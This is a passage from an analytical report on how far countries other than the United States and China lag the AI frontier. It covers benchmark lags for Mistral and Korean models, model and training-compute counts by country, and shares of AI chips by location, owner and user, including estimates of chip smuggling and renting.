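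Version 5 changes the lags only if it changes the order of the models, because a lag depends on their order and dates, not on the gaps between their scores. The order of the open models seems to have changed little, since the scores of twelve of them fell by similar amounts. The finished Mistral Large 4 came out a month after the preview and scored only a point more, which adds about a month to the lag.

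The ranking of open models relative to closed American ones may have changed more. If older closed models held their scores as well as Opus 5.5 did, some that used to rank below Mistral's model would now rank above it. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is a plausible example, and would make the lag eleven months.

| | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 (preview) | 26 (finished version) |
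| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Gap | 20 points | 32 points |
| Estimated lag | 5 to 8 months | 6 to 11 months |

The gap in points grew by 60 per cent, but the lag may have grown by only a month. The model would therefore count as near the frontier under a twelve-month cut-off, but probably not under a six-month one. It fails a ten-point cut-off on either version. Disagreement about whether France has a near-frontier model could easily come from measuring the gap in different units.

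### The best third-country models since 2023

Epoch's ECI scores allow comparison over a longer period because they use the same scale every year. The table uses the data behind Epoch's US–China comparison. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed Falcon-40B, and Mistral developed the other two models.

| Model | Released | ECI | Best model anywhere at the time | Gap in points | Lag |
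|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 101.7 | GPT-4 (125.8) | 24 | at least 6 months |
| Mistral NeMo | July 2024 | 117.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 12 | 16 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | o3 (146.8) | 12 | 5 to 8 months |

Falcon's lag is a minimum because the ECI data begin in January 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Epoch dates to November 2022, scores 116.6, but an earlier model without a score may have reached Falcon's level first.

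Mistral NeMo and Mistral Medium 3 were each 12 points behind the best model, but Mistral NeMo was behind by at least twice as many months. The frontier had risen by only about four points in the 15 months after GPT-4's release, so a model 12 points behind in July 2024 still scored below GPT-4. The frontier then rose by almost 17 points in ten months, so a 12-point gap meant a shorter lag. Epoch found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

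The 16-month figure probably makes third countries look weaker than they were, because NeMo was a small model and Mistral already offered a larger and stronger one.

The lag for Mistral Medium 3 is a range because it is unclear which model first passed it. OpenAI's o1 was above 134.9 by December 2024, and a preview of o1 may have been above it in September. Uncertainty in Mistral Medium 3's score affects the lag much more. Epoch's 90 per cent range for the score runs from 124.9 to 136.5. If the score were at the bottom of that range, the original GPT-4 would already have matched it, and the lag would be almost 26 months.

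Epoch's US–China data end too early to include the newer candidates: K-EXAONE from South Korea's LG AI Research, Motif 3 and Mistral Large 4. The only continuous evidence for 2026 is the Intelligence Index, and it is continuous only within a single version.

Early in the year Mistral was far behind. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) calls Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model released in December 2025, the company's most capable model to date. It scored 23 on version 4.0. Two other Mistral models, Mistral Small 4 and Magistral Medium 1.2, scored 27. On the same version, GPT-5.5 reached 60 in April and the best open models reached 54.

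South Korea then probably led the third countries for some months. LG came first in the January round of the government's contest, and Kan and colleagues rank July's Motif 3 above every other open model from outside China. Artificial Analysis' October headline about France implies that Mistral Large 4 overtook Motif 3 and all other third-country models.

Mistral Large 4 was a large step for Mistral. It scores 26 points on version 5, compared with 5 for Mistral Medium 3.5, the company's next-best model with a score. The new model is also much bigger, with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time.

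The third-country lag has no clear trend over these three years. It depends on when one of a few developers last released a good model, and it grows until the next release. Lags measured on release day are therefore lower than averages that include the waiting time, such as the one Epoch reports for China. Comparing Mistral's five to eight months with China's seven would wrongly suggest that France and China are level. It is fairer to compare Mistral's figure with Kimi K3's five weeks, since both are release-day lags from the Intelligence Index.

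### Strengths and models the scores leave out

A general index can hide a strong result in one field. Mistral Large 4's best result was on a cybersecurity test, according to Downing. Cybersecurity skill adds little to the total in version 5 of the index, which has no separate test for hacking, although Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks. For a government worried about attacks on hospitals or power stations, the cybersecurity result may matter more than the overall figure of 26.

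The Intelligence Index also tests models mainly in English. Artificial Analysis measures performance in other languages separately and does not count the results in the total. Many developers in third countries build models largely for their own languages, and their index scores do not reflect how well the models perform in those languages.

The choice of judges may also put third-country models at a small disadvantage. Artificial Analysis uses one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the direct comparisons in AA-Briefcase, partly to reduce bias towards any one company's models. This would not remove any preference the three judges share for the style of American models over French or Korean ones. Nobody seems to have measured such a preference, but its effect is probably minor because these comparisons affect only part of a test worth 15 per cent.

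Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because they make lags look too short. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Measuring the lag from the announcement would put China almost twelve months behind on 11 December 2025 instead of eight. Leading developers usually have better models in-house than the ones they sell, and they would keep those models under an agreement to stop training. Third-country developers may also hold models back, but they have less reason to, since they need to show customers and investors what they can do.

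The opposite error comes from testing too few models. If the best third-country model has no score, the measured lag is too long. Motif and LG are less familiar to Western testers than Mistral, and even Mistral's models are missing many scores. Artificial Analysis lists eleven models that Mistral offers, one of which is the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Only five of Mistral's own ten have a version 5 score, and three of those are different forms of Mistral Large 4.

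## Counting developers, models and training compute by country

The lag describes only the best model from outside the United States and China, so it does not show how many companies outside those two countries train large models. Analysts use three other measures, which weight models differently. A count of notable models gives equal weight to every model that a curator considers important. A count above a compute threshold gives equal weight to every model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. A sum of training compute weights each model by its FLOP, so the result depends mostly on the largest training runs.

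All three usually rest on Epoch AI's databases, so they share the same gaps.

### Notable models

Stanford HAI publishes the best-known count of notable models by country in its yearly AI Index. For 2025, it credited the United States with 50 models, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom with one each. If that list is complete, countries other than the United States and China made 8 of 88 models, or 9 per cent. Hong Kong, which the chart lists separately, also had one, and counting it as part of China leaves the share at 9 per cent. LG AI Research made four of the five South Korean models, which is half of the total from outside the United States and China.

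The list is incomplete. A separate breakdown by type of developer adds up to 95 models. The American, Chinese and Hong Kong totals cover at most 81, which leaves at least 14, but the chart shows only eight from third countries. Some of the other six may have no country on record. If all six come from third countries, those countries' share is about 15 per cent.

The same check works for two earlier editions, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which has the counts for 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which has those for 2024. In all three editions, a model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. The last column of the table avoids this double counting by subtracting the American and Chinese totals from the number of models.

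| Year | US | China | Third-country credits shown | Share of credits | All models | Models left after subtracting the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 33 | 30% | 89 | at least 13 (15%) |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 7 | 11% | 61 | at least 6 (10%) |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 8 | 9% | 95 | at least 14 (15%) |

Third countries' share of the credits fell from 30 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent two years later, which suggests a collapse. The 2023 figure is slightly low because that year's chart lists only ten countries. A second chart gives the European Union and Britain 25 models together, eight more than the combined total for France, Germany and Britain. Including those eight raises third countries' 2023 share to 35 per cent.

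But the last column shows no decline. Many of the third-country credits in 2023 probably came from papers that also had American or Chinese authors. Academic papers often have authors in several countries, and universities helped develop 36 of that year's 89 notable models but only six of the 95 in 2025. So the fall in credits may largely reflect fewer international papers on the list, rather than fewer models made by third countries alone.

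Epoch also keeps adding models from past years to its database. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition had 61 notable models for 2024, and a chart in the 2026 edition shows 98. The total for 2023 grew from 89 to 105 and then to 119. The 2025 figures come from a copy of the database made on 12 February 2026, so they will probably grow too.

The selection rules also seem to have changed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the database as of June 2026, requires over 5,000 citations for a model to qualify as highly cited, but Epoch AI's main page for the same data still gives the figure as 1,000. The lower figure is presumably out of date, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for the change, so outsiders cannot easily tell which editions it affected. With changing rules and incomplete years, the three editions do not support a claim that the third-country share has fallen.

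The result can differ more between lists than it does over two years. The 2024 edition also used a Stanford database to count foundation models, which are very large models that can be adapted to many tasks. For 2023, third countries had 28 of 157 credits on that list, or 18 per cent. France had eight notable models but one foundation model, while Britain had four notable models and eight foundation models.

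Britain's low figure for 2025 is also odd because Google's 12 notable models that year include the work of London-based Google DeepMind. Applying the one-author rule strictly should therefore give Britain more than one model. Moving all 12 from the United States to Britain would raise the third-country share from 9 per cent to over 20 per cent.

### How selection by notability affects the count

Apart from citations, a model can qualify as notable through a high training cost, more than a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised benchmark, or historical significance. Epoch's staff can also add a model at their discretion.

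The cost test becomes harder to pass over time. A model must have cost more than $1 million to train, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A $5 million training run would qualify while the record stood at $400 million, but not once it reached $600 million. A developer in Seoul or Paris could spend the same amount every year and drop out of the count because American companies were spending more.

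The benchmark criterion is also easier for models from some countries to meet. To count, a benchmark needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a suitable peer-reviewed paper. Popular English benchmarks meet these conditions easily, but a good Korean or Arabic benchmark may not, in which case a model that leads in its own language would need to qualify some other way.

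Finally, the count includes only models that Epoch has noticed. Epoch follows news coverage, benchmarks and releases from the main labs. It adds a model as prominent as GPT-4 within days, but a less prominent one can take months. Stanford HAI warned in its 2025 edition that this process may overlook countries that get less coverage. These biases mostly lower the third-country count, though they matter less for models near the frontier, which attract attention wherever they come from.

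### Models above a compute threshold

Counting only models above a compute threshold removes most of the curator's judgement about which to include. Epoch calls a model large-scale if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs at least a few hundred thousand dollars. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about a month to do that much computation. Many companies and universities can afford this, so counting the countries with models above the threshold shows how many can train a sizeable model at all.

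*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) presented the first version of the dataset, with 81 models from 18 countries. Another 86 models might have qualified, but their developers had not confirmed enough about the training.

The dataset has since grown. According to a later summary by Epoch AI, American developers made over half of the known large-scale models and Chinese developers a quarter. All other countries would account for less than a quarter if each model counted for only one country, but some count for two. The European Union had 45 models and the United Kingdom 42. The British total is probably this high because of DeepMind.

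The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that models trained with more compute than this pose systemic risk. Their developers have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, though they can contest the presumption. The rule covers any model offered in the European Union, whatever country its developer is from.

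By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Three came from third countries:

- **Mistral Large** (France): 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- **Mistral Large 2** (France): 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- **Metabrain** (Saudi Arabia), from the oil company Aramco: 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These are rough figures. For Mistral Large, Epoch divided the known cost of training by the price that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charged for computing time. It calculated Metabrain's compute from its parameter count and the amount of training data. For Mistral Large 2, it combined what it knew about the earlier model and the training cluster with an estimate from benchmark scores.

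That last method assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute. Epoch tested it on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. An overestimate of that size would put Mistral Large 2 just below the threshold, and an overestimate of only 10 per cent would put the other two just below it. But Epoch also lists 22 more models that it thinks fell short of the threshold but cannot rule out.

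The test also shows that the method can overestimate training compute for developers that get good scores from little compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the threshold. Several third-country developers also aim for good scores from little compute because they have few chips.

The third-country share falls from perhaps a quarter at 10²³ FLOP to 9 per cent at 10²⁵ and zero at 10²⁶. Only two models on the list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, have estimates as high as 10²⁶. Because the share depends on the threshold, any figure for "large" models should state the threshold used.

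The third-country share of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will probably not stay at zero. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Third-country models will almost certainly be among them, even if their developers are no closer to the frontier than today. Epoch's separate definition of a frontier model avoids this problem with a fixed threshold by including only models that were in the top ten by training compute at release.

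### Adding up the FLOP

The third count adds up the training compute of each country's models and divides the sum by the world total, so one very large training run can outweigh dozens of others.

Suppose that third countries release 30 models in a year, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and that an American company releases just one, trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (This is Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.) Third countries made 30 of the 31 models, or 97 per cent. Their share of the compute is:

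(30 × 10²⁴) / (30 × 10²⁴ + 460 × 10²⁴) = 30 / 490 ≈ 6 per cent

They would have to release 460 such models to equal the American one.

The real data show the same effect, but it is smaller. Epoch gives a numerical estimate of compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list. The table counts DeepMind's models as American, and its percentages come from adding up Epoch's figures.

| Models over 10²⁵ FLOP, to mid-2025 | United States | China | Third countries |
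|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (12) | 7 (58%) | 3 (25%) | 2 (17%) |
| Models (33) | 26 (79%) | 4 (12%) | 3 (9%) |
| Total compute of the 25 models with estimates | 1.1 × 10²⁷ (90%) | 8.4 × 10²⁵ (7%) | 4.3 × 10²⁵ (3%) |
| Largest run with an estimate | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Third countries have a sixth of the developers but about a thirtieth of the training compute. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37 per cent of the world total, more than ten times as much as the three third-country models combined.

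In the table, China is closer to third countries than to the United States. Compared with Mistral Large 2, China's largest training run used less than twice as much compute, and the largest American run used 22 times as much. The United States and China together account for nearly all the compute on this list, mostly because of the United States.

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg, a commentator on technology and business, did this kind of sum year by year for Epoch's whole database of notable models and also found that the United States and China have nearly all of the estimated compute. Poleg divides each model equally between the countries associated with it. In the list above, that would give Britain half of the compute for the two Gemini models with estimates and raise the third-country share from 3 per cent to 6 per cent.

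Yearly shares need particular care because a few releases can swing them. All three third-country models on the list came out in 2024, when they made up about 14 per cent of the estimated compute. In the first half of 2025 the share was zero. Mistral could still train large models, but it had no release in that period that Epoch placed above the threshold.

The size of a country's largest training run is a better guide than its total training compute to who could train a dangerous model. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, used the same estimated compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

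### What undisclosed compute does to the shares

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish how large their leading models are, how much data they were trained on or how long training took. Stanford HAI notes that this makes recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute hard to substantiate. Comparisons with third countries are hard to substantiate for the same reason.

Missing estimates make the third-country share of compute look too large. All eight models on Epoch's list that lack a compute estimate are American, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the third-country share would fall from 3.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. The existing estimates are also uncertain. In Epoch's main database, even a figure labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 30.

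Compute totals for recent years can also be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, Epoch sometimes adds a model before estimating its compute. Until the estimate is added, the model is included in counts of notable models but not in total FLOP.

The search for large models probably causes an error in the other direction. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven organisations that it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Six are American and one is Chinese. It looked only briefly at other developers in its database, and used general leaderboards and two Chinese ones to find lesser-known labs. Epoch could easily have missed a large Japanese or Emirati model that did badly on those leaderboards or never appeared on them.

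This second error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Epoch found three third-country models of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would need to have missed nine more such models for the third-country share of compute to reach 10 per cent. A few per cent is therefore a fairly safe estimate up to mid-2025, though none of the numbers behind it is precise. There is less evidence for 2026, when both Mistral and the largest American companies have trained much bigger models.

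### The leading developers

The table lists some of the leading developers outside the United States and China. It leaves out DeepMind, which has an American parent, and Sakana AI, whose best system depends on American models. A dash means the compute is unknown.

| Country | Developer | Best current model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | Near 10²⁵, perhaps above | Published or promised |
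| South Korea | Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | Probably below 10²⁵ | Yes |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | – | Yes |
| UAE | MBZUAI | K2 Think V2 | Probably below 10²⁵ | Yes |
| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon family | – | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ | – | Unclear; customers can run it privately |
| Japan | Preferred Networks | PLaMo | – | Some versions |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No known release |

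The entry for Mistral Large 4 is based on the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. The model uses only some of its parameters at a time, and the rule counts just those 52 billion active parameters. Training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP if Mistral used more than about 32 trillion tokens. Leading developers now train on tens of trillions, so the model could be above or below that threshold. K2 Think V2 has 70 billion parameters and would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach it, which is a lot for a university. Motif's cluster was probably too small for a run of that size alongside its experiments.

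Even if Mistral used 50 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimate for Mistral Large 2. A much stronger model could have used less compute because a model with few active parameters gets more capability from each FLOP, and developers have improved their data and methods since 2024.

Several of these developers may have little interest in training at the largest scale. Axios describes versions of PLaMo for finance, health care and manufacturing, and says that Falcon models are designed for reasoning and smaller devices. South Korea's Naver tailors its HyperCLOVA X model to the Korean market, and Rakuten similarly tailors its models to Japanese speakers. Their absence from a list of very large models is therefore weak evidence about what they could do if they had more money and a reason to spend it on larger models.

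Russia and India have no row because there is too little evidence to identify either country's leading model and its compute. Russia is among the 17 countries outside the United States and China with a model above 10²³ FLOP in the August 2026 data behind Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025). India is missing from those data, although Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine are included. A large Indian company has ample resources for a training run of that size, so India's absence is more likely due to unpublished training details or a gap in the search than to a lack of ability.

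## Measuring AI chips by location, owner and user

Released models show which countries have trained at a large scale so far, but chips are a better guide to which countries could do so next. Chips can be hard to assign to a single country, however. Oracle, an American company, has a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam, and its tenants are likely Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Those chips count towards Indonesia by location, the United States by owner and China by user, so only a count by location adds them to the share outside the United States and China.

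### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese news outlet SUN Media noted in its report on Epoch's estimate, so most chips must cross a border before anyone can use them. Epoch estimates each country's share from the customs records of these shipments and adds the chips that China makes for itself. An error in the Chinese production figures would hardly change the third-country share, because Epoch expects Huawei, the best-known Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

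Epoch measures computing power as well as the number of chips, which makes a large difference for China. China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. The average chip in China was therefore only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. (China's 18 per cent of chips and third countries' 18 per cent of compute are the same number by coincidence, and are easy to confuse.)

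The newsletter also gives the American share for each period. The last column here is simply the rest.

| Period | United States' share of new AI compute | All other countries, including China |
|---|---|---|
| Each year from 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% | 37–40% |
| 2025 | about 72% | about 28% |
| January to June 2026 | 78% | 22% |

If China received its usual 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, third countries received about 12 per cent, well below their 18 per cent share for the whole period.

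The supply of AI chips outside the United States grew even as its share of the total fell, because the total grew so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the 28 per cent that went outside the United States in 2025 provided about 1.8 times as much compute as went there in 2024, when the share was larger. A country's share can therefore fall every year while its ability to train a given model increases substantially.

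The 18 per cent covers very different places. Chips in France or South Korea are near developers who might use them for a large model, while some of the biggest data centres in Malaysia mainly serve tenants from China. Judging who might train a frontier model therefore requires a breakdown by country, and preferably by tenant.

### Why an older dataset gives 10 per cent

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a different split. In its dataset of large computing clusters, the United States had about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for other countries.

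The two results count different sets of chips, so they don't show that the third-country share almost doubled in a year and a half or that China's fell by a third. The older dataset covers individual supercomputers that researchers managed to identify, so it leaves out chips in small server rooms and in undisclosed large clusters. The customs estimate starts from shipments and includes both. Epoch's yearly figures also contradict such a trend, since the American share of new compute rose in 2025 and again in 2026.

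Coverage is worst for China. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis of Epoch's cluster data through July 2025 includes only verified Chinese systems and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Adding the missing Chinese systems would push the third-country share below 10 per cent, although adding those missing from third countries would raise it.

Part of the difference between 10 and 18 per cent could be real. If third countries have more of their chips in small installations, their share of supercomputers should be lower than their share of all chips. The lower figure might then be more relevant for questions about large training runs. However, the gaps in the older dataset are too large for confidence in this explanation.

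### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

Epoch estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then allocates them to owners using chip companies' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. The method works best for the handful of giant buyers whose spending investors follow closely, and less well for buyers such as a Japanese telephone company or a Saudi state fund.

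Subtracting the two figures from 100 leaves 24 per cent, but third countries own only part of that, because the remainder also includes several large American owners. One is xAI, which had roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, judging by a comparison in Epoch's work on smuggling. Another is CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI. American universities, government laboratories and smaller companies are also in the remainder.

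The remainder also includes chips smuggled into China, perhaps another 3 per cent of the world's compute, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of the Chinese category. Without xAI and the smuggled chips, the remainder falls from 24 to 18 per cent. Removing CoreWeave and the other American owners would reduce it further, so third-country organisations probably own well under 18 per cent.

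The American shares by location (72 per cent) and by owner (71 per cent) are also similar by coincidence. The share by location includes chips in the United States that belong to xAI or to foreigners, and the share by owner includes Google's and Microsoft's chips in Europe and Asia. By the end of 2025 the American share by location must have been below 72 per cent, because it was 60 to 63 per cent in the earlier years. The five cloud companies and xAI together owned about 74 per cent, so some American-owned chips must be abroad, where they count towards the third-country share by location.

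American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a rougher count by the University of Oxford, reported in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. European companies have about 5 per cent of these 132 hubs. The count is weak evidence about computing power because a hub with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with hundreds of thousands. The article also says that the United States and China control 90 per cent of global computing power, but gives no method for the figure.

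### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. Counting chips by owner would therefore greatly understate both companies' ability to train models.

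China's share of the world's AI compute is about 5 per cent by owner, 10 per cent by location and 12 or 13 per cent by user. The user figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimated in April 2026 that Chinese organisations had access to about an eighth of the total, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

There is no comparable figure for third countries. When Epoch introduced its ownership data, it planned to estimate next how much compute the leading developers use, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and the frontier-model divisions of Google and Meta. All four count as American if developers are classified by headquarters. Estimates for them would help show how much compute a frontier developer needs, but not how much Mistral or LG has.

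"User" can also mean either the developer who decides what the chips compute or the customer who uses the output. When a bank in Paris sends questions to Claude, Anthropic is the user in the first sense and the bank is the user in the second. For an agreement that limits training, the relevant user is the developer. Counting the bank's use as French would credit France with computing power that the country can't redirect to a training run.

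Third countries' share of AI chips is probably lower when counted by developer than by location, because Chinese and American developers use many of the chips in third countries. Third-country developers rent some chips in the United States, but few of these developers train models large enough to make up the difference.

| View | What it measures | United States | China | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
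| Location | AI compute supplied from 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Location, large clusters only | Supercomputers identified by 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Owner | AI compute at the end of 2025 | at least 74% | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | probably well under 18% |
| User | Compute that organisations can access, April 2026 | no estimate | about an eighth | no estimate |

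### Smuggled and rented chips

A customs record shows where a chip arrived, but the chip may have moved since. If a company imports servers into Malaysia and secretly sends them on to China, a simple count of imports still includes them in Malaysia's total.

Researchers can look for smuggled chips by comparing the trade records of the exporting and importing countries, since a legal shipment should appear in both. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, but customs categories are broad and two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons. At an assumed $40,000 per H100, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would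 buy about 80,000 chips.

The total is probably much larger. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the computing power in China. Epoch is especially unsure how much smuggling has gone undetected and how many of the missing chips reached China.

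Public records tend to undercount chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only the chips they mentioned explicitly. It also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company with unclear ownership and possible ties to China, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. ChinaTalk puts the company's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more and says US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation.

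If Epoch's 18 per cent for third countries still included all the smuggled chips, subtracting the median estimate would leave about 15 per cent, and subtracting the top of the range would leave about 11 per cent. But the full correction may be too large, because China's share in the customs estimate may already include many of the smuggled chips, and subtracting them again would count them twice. Three times 660,000 is about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10 per cent of a world total of 20 million, which matches China's share in that estimate. Some of the smuggled chips could also have gone to China through the United States, in which case the correction would come out of the American share.

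Renting is legally and physically different because the chips stay where they are. ChinaTalk estimates that compute rented abroad makes up about a fifth of China's supply as of November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but most of the difference presumably comes from its new model rather than a change in the actual share. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a similar result for 2026, with 1 million rented H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report.

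Rented chips matter more for frontier training than their overall share suggests, because they tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The chips that Chinese developers rent in third countries make up almost 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, if the world's stock reaches about 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That projection starts from 17 million and applies Epoch's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. Epoch put the stock at more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder, and ChinaTalk cited an Epoch figure of 20 million in April.

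Counting all the smuggled and rented chips as China's would therefore reduce the third-country share from 18 to about 12 per cent. The share would fall further if the chips that American developers use abroad were counted as American, but nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

The US rule of 16 November requires a data centre abroad to obtain a licence for its chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. If Chinese tenants have to leave, other customers could rent the same machines, and the third-country share by user might rise even if no chips move. The effect depends largely on enforcement and on how broadly officials interpret an exemption for systems that only rank or recommend content.

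### Whether third countries have enough for a large training run

A small share of a very large stock can be plenty for one model. Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly larger than Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, the largest run in its data to mid-2025. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at peak, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the number of chips needed is:

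5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000

Eighteen per cent of 17 million is about 3 million H100-equivalents. On paper, third countries could have trained almost 19 such models at once at the start of 2026. Subtracting a third of the chips to account for smuggling and renting would still have left enough for 12.

Nobody could have used most of those chips for a single training run. The chips in a run work on different parts of the same calculation and exchange results at every step, so a slow connection delays them all. Google can split a run between data centres because it owns the buildings and the fast links between them, and uses its own chips in each building. The chips in third countries belong to many separate owners, who have no such links and bought the chips for other work.

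The clusters that third-country developers are known to control can be much smaller. South Korea's Motif, for example, has about 1,700 H100-equivalents. It would need almost 100 times as many for the example run, which would take about 23 years on its existing cluster.

Some data centres in third countries are large enough for the example run, but their tenants are often Chinese. ChinaTalk reports that three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the computing power at the foreign sites in Epoch's data that probably serve Chinese tenants. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If the three Johor centres received 94 per cent of that, they gained an average of over 200,000 each, more than the example run needs. The company that runs the two largest gets 69 per cent of its revenue from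 one customer, probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to ChinaTalk.

The example run is also getting old, and no figures have been published for current runs, so the best available guide is the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the training compute of the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continued from Grok-3's release in February 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would be nearly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would need about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, almost two-thirds of the number that third countries had at the start of that year.

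This extrapolation could easily be off severalfold, and developers now also use a lot of computation after the main stage of training. Still, it suggests how quickly the number of chips needed to match the leading developers is rising. At the beginning of 2026, third countries had plenty of chips to repeat the largest training run of early 2025, if someone could bring 160,000 of them together. Matching the leaders of late 2026 would be nearly impossible without building a new cluster for the purpose.

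Pooling resources could help with that. GZERO Media reports that French President Emmanuel Macron has invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada, along with the Gulf states, to combine their computing power and investment. Jointly funding one large cluster seems much more practical than linking their existing chips. The partners would still need to agree on where to put it and whose researchers get to use it.

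### Announced capacity and the outlook to 2030

Governments and companies have announced several projects large enough to matter. The table lists one each for Europe, the Gulf, India and South Korea, all from 2025. The conversions to H100-equivalents are rough. They assume that each new chip equals 2.2 H100s and that a gigawatt of power supports 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about the world average in January 2026 according to The Decoder's figures.

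| Place | Announced plan | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Who would own or run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | 1.1 million | European public–private groups |
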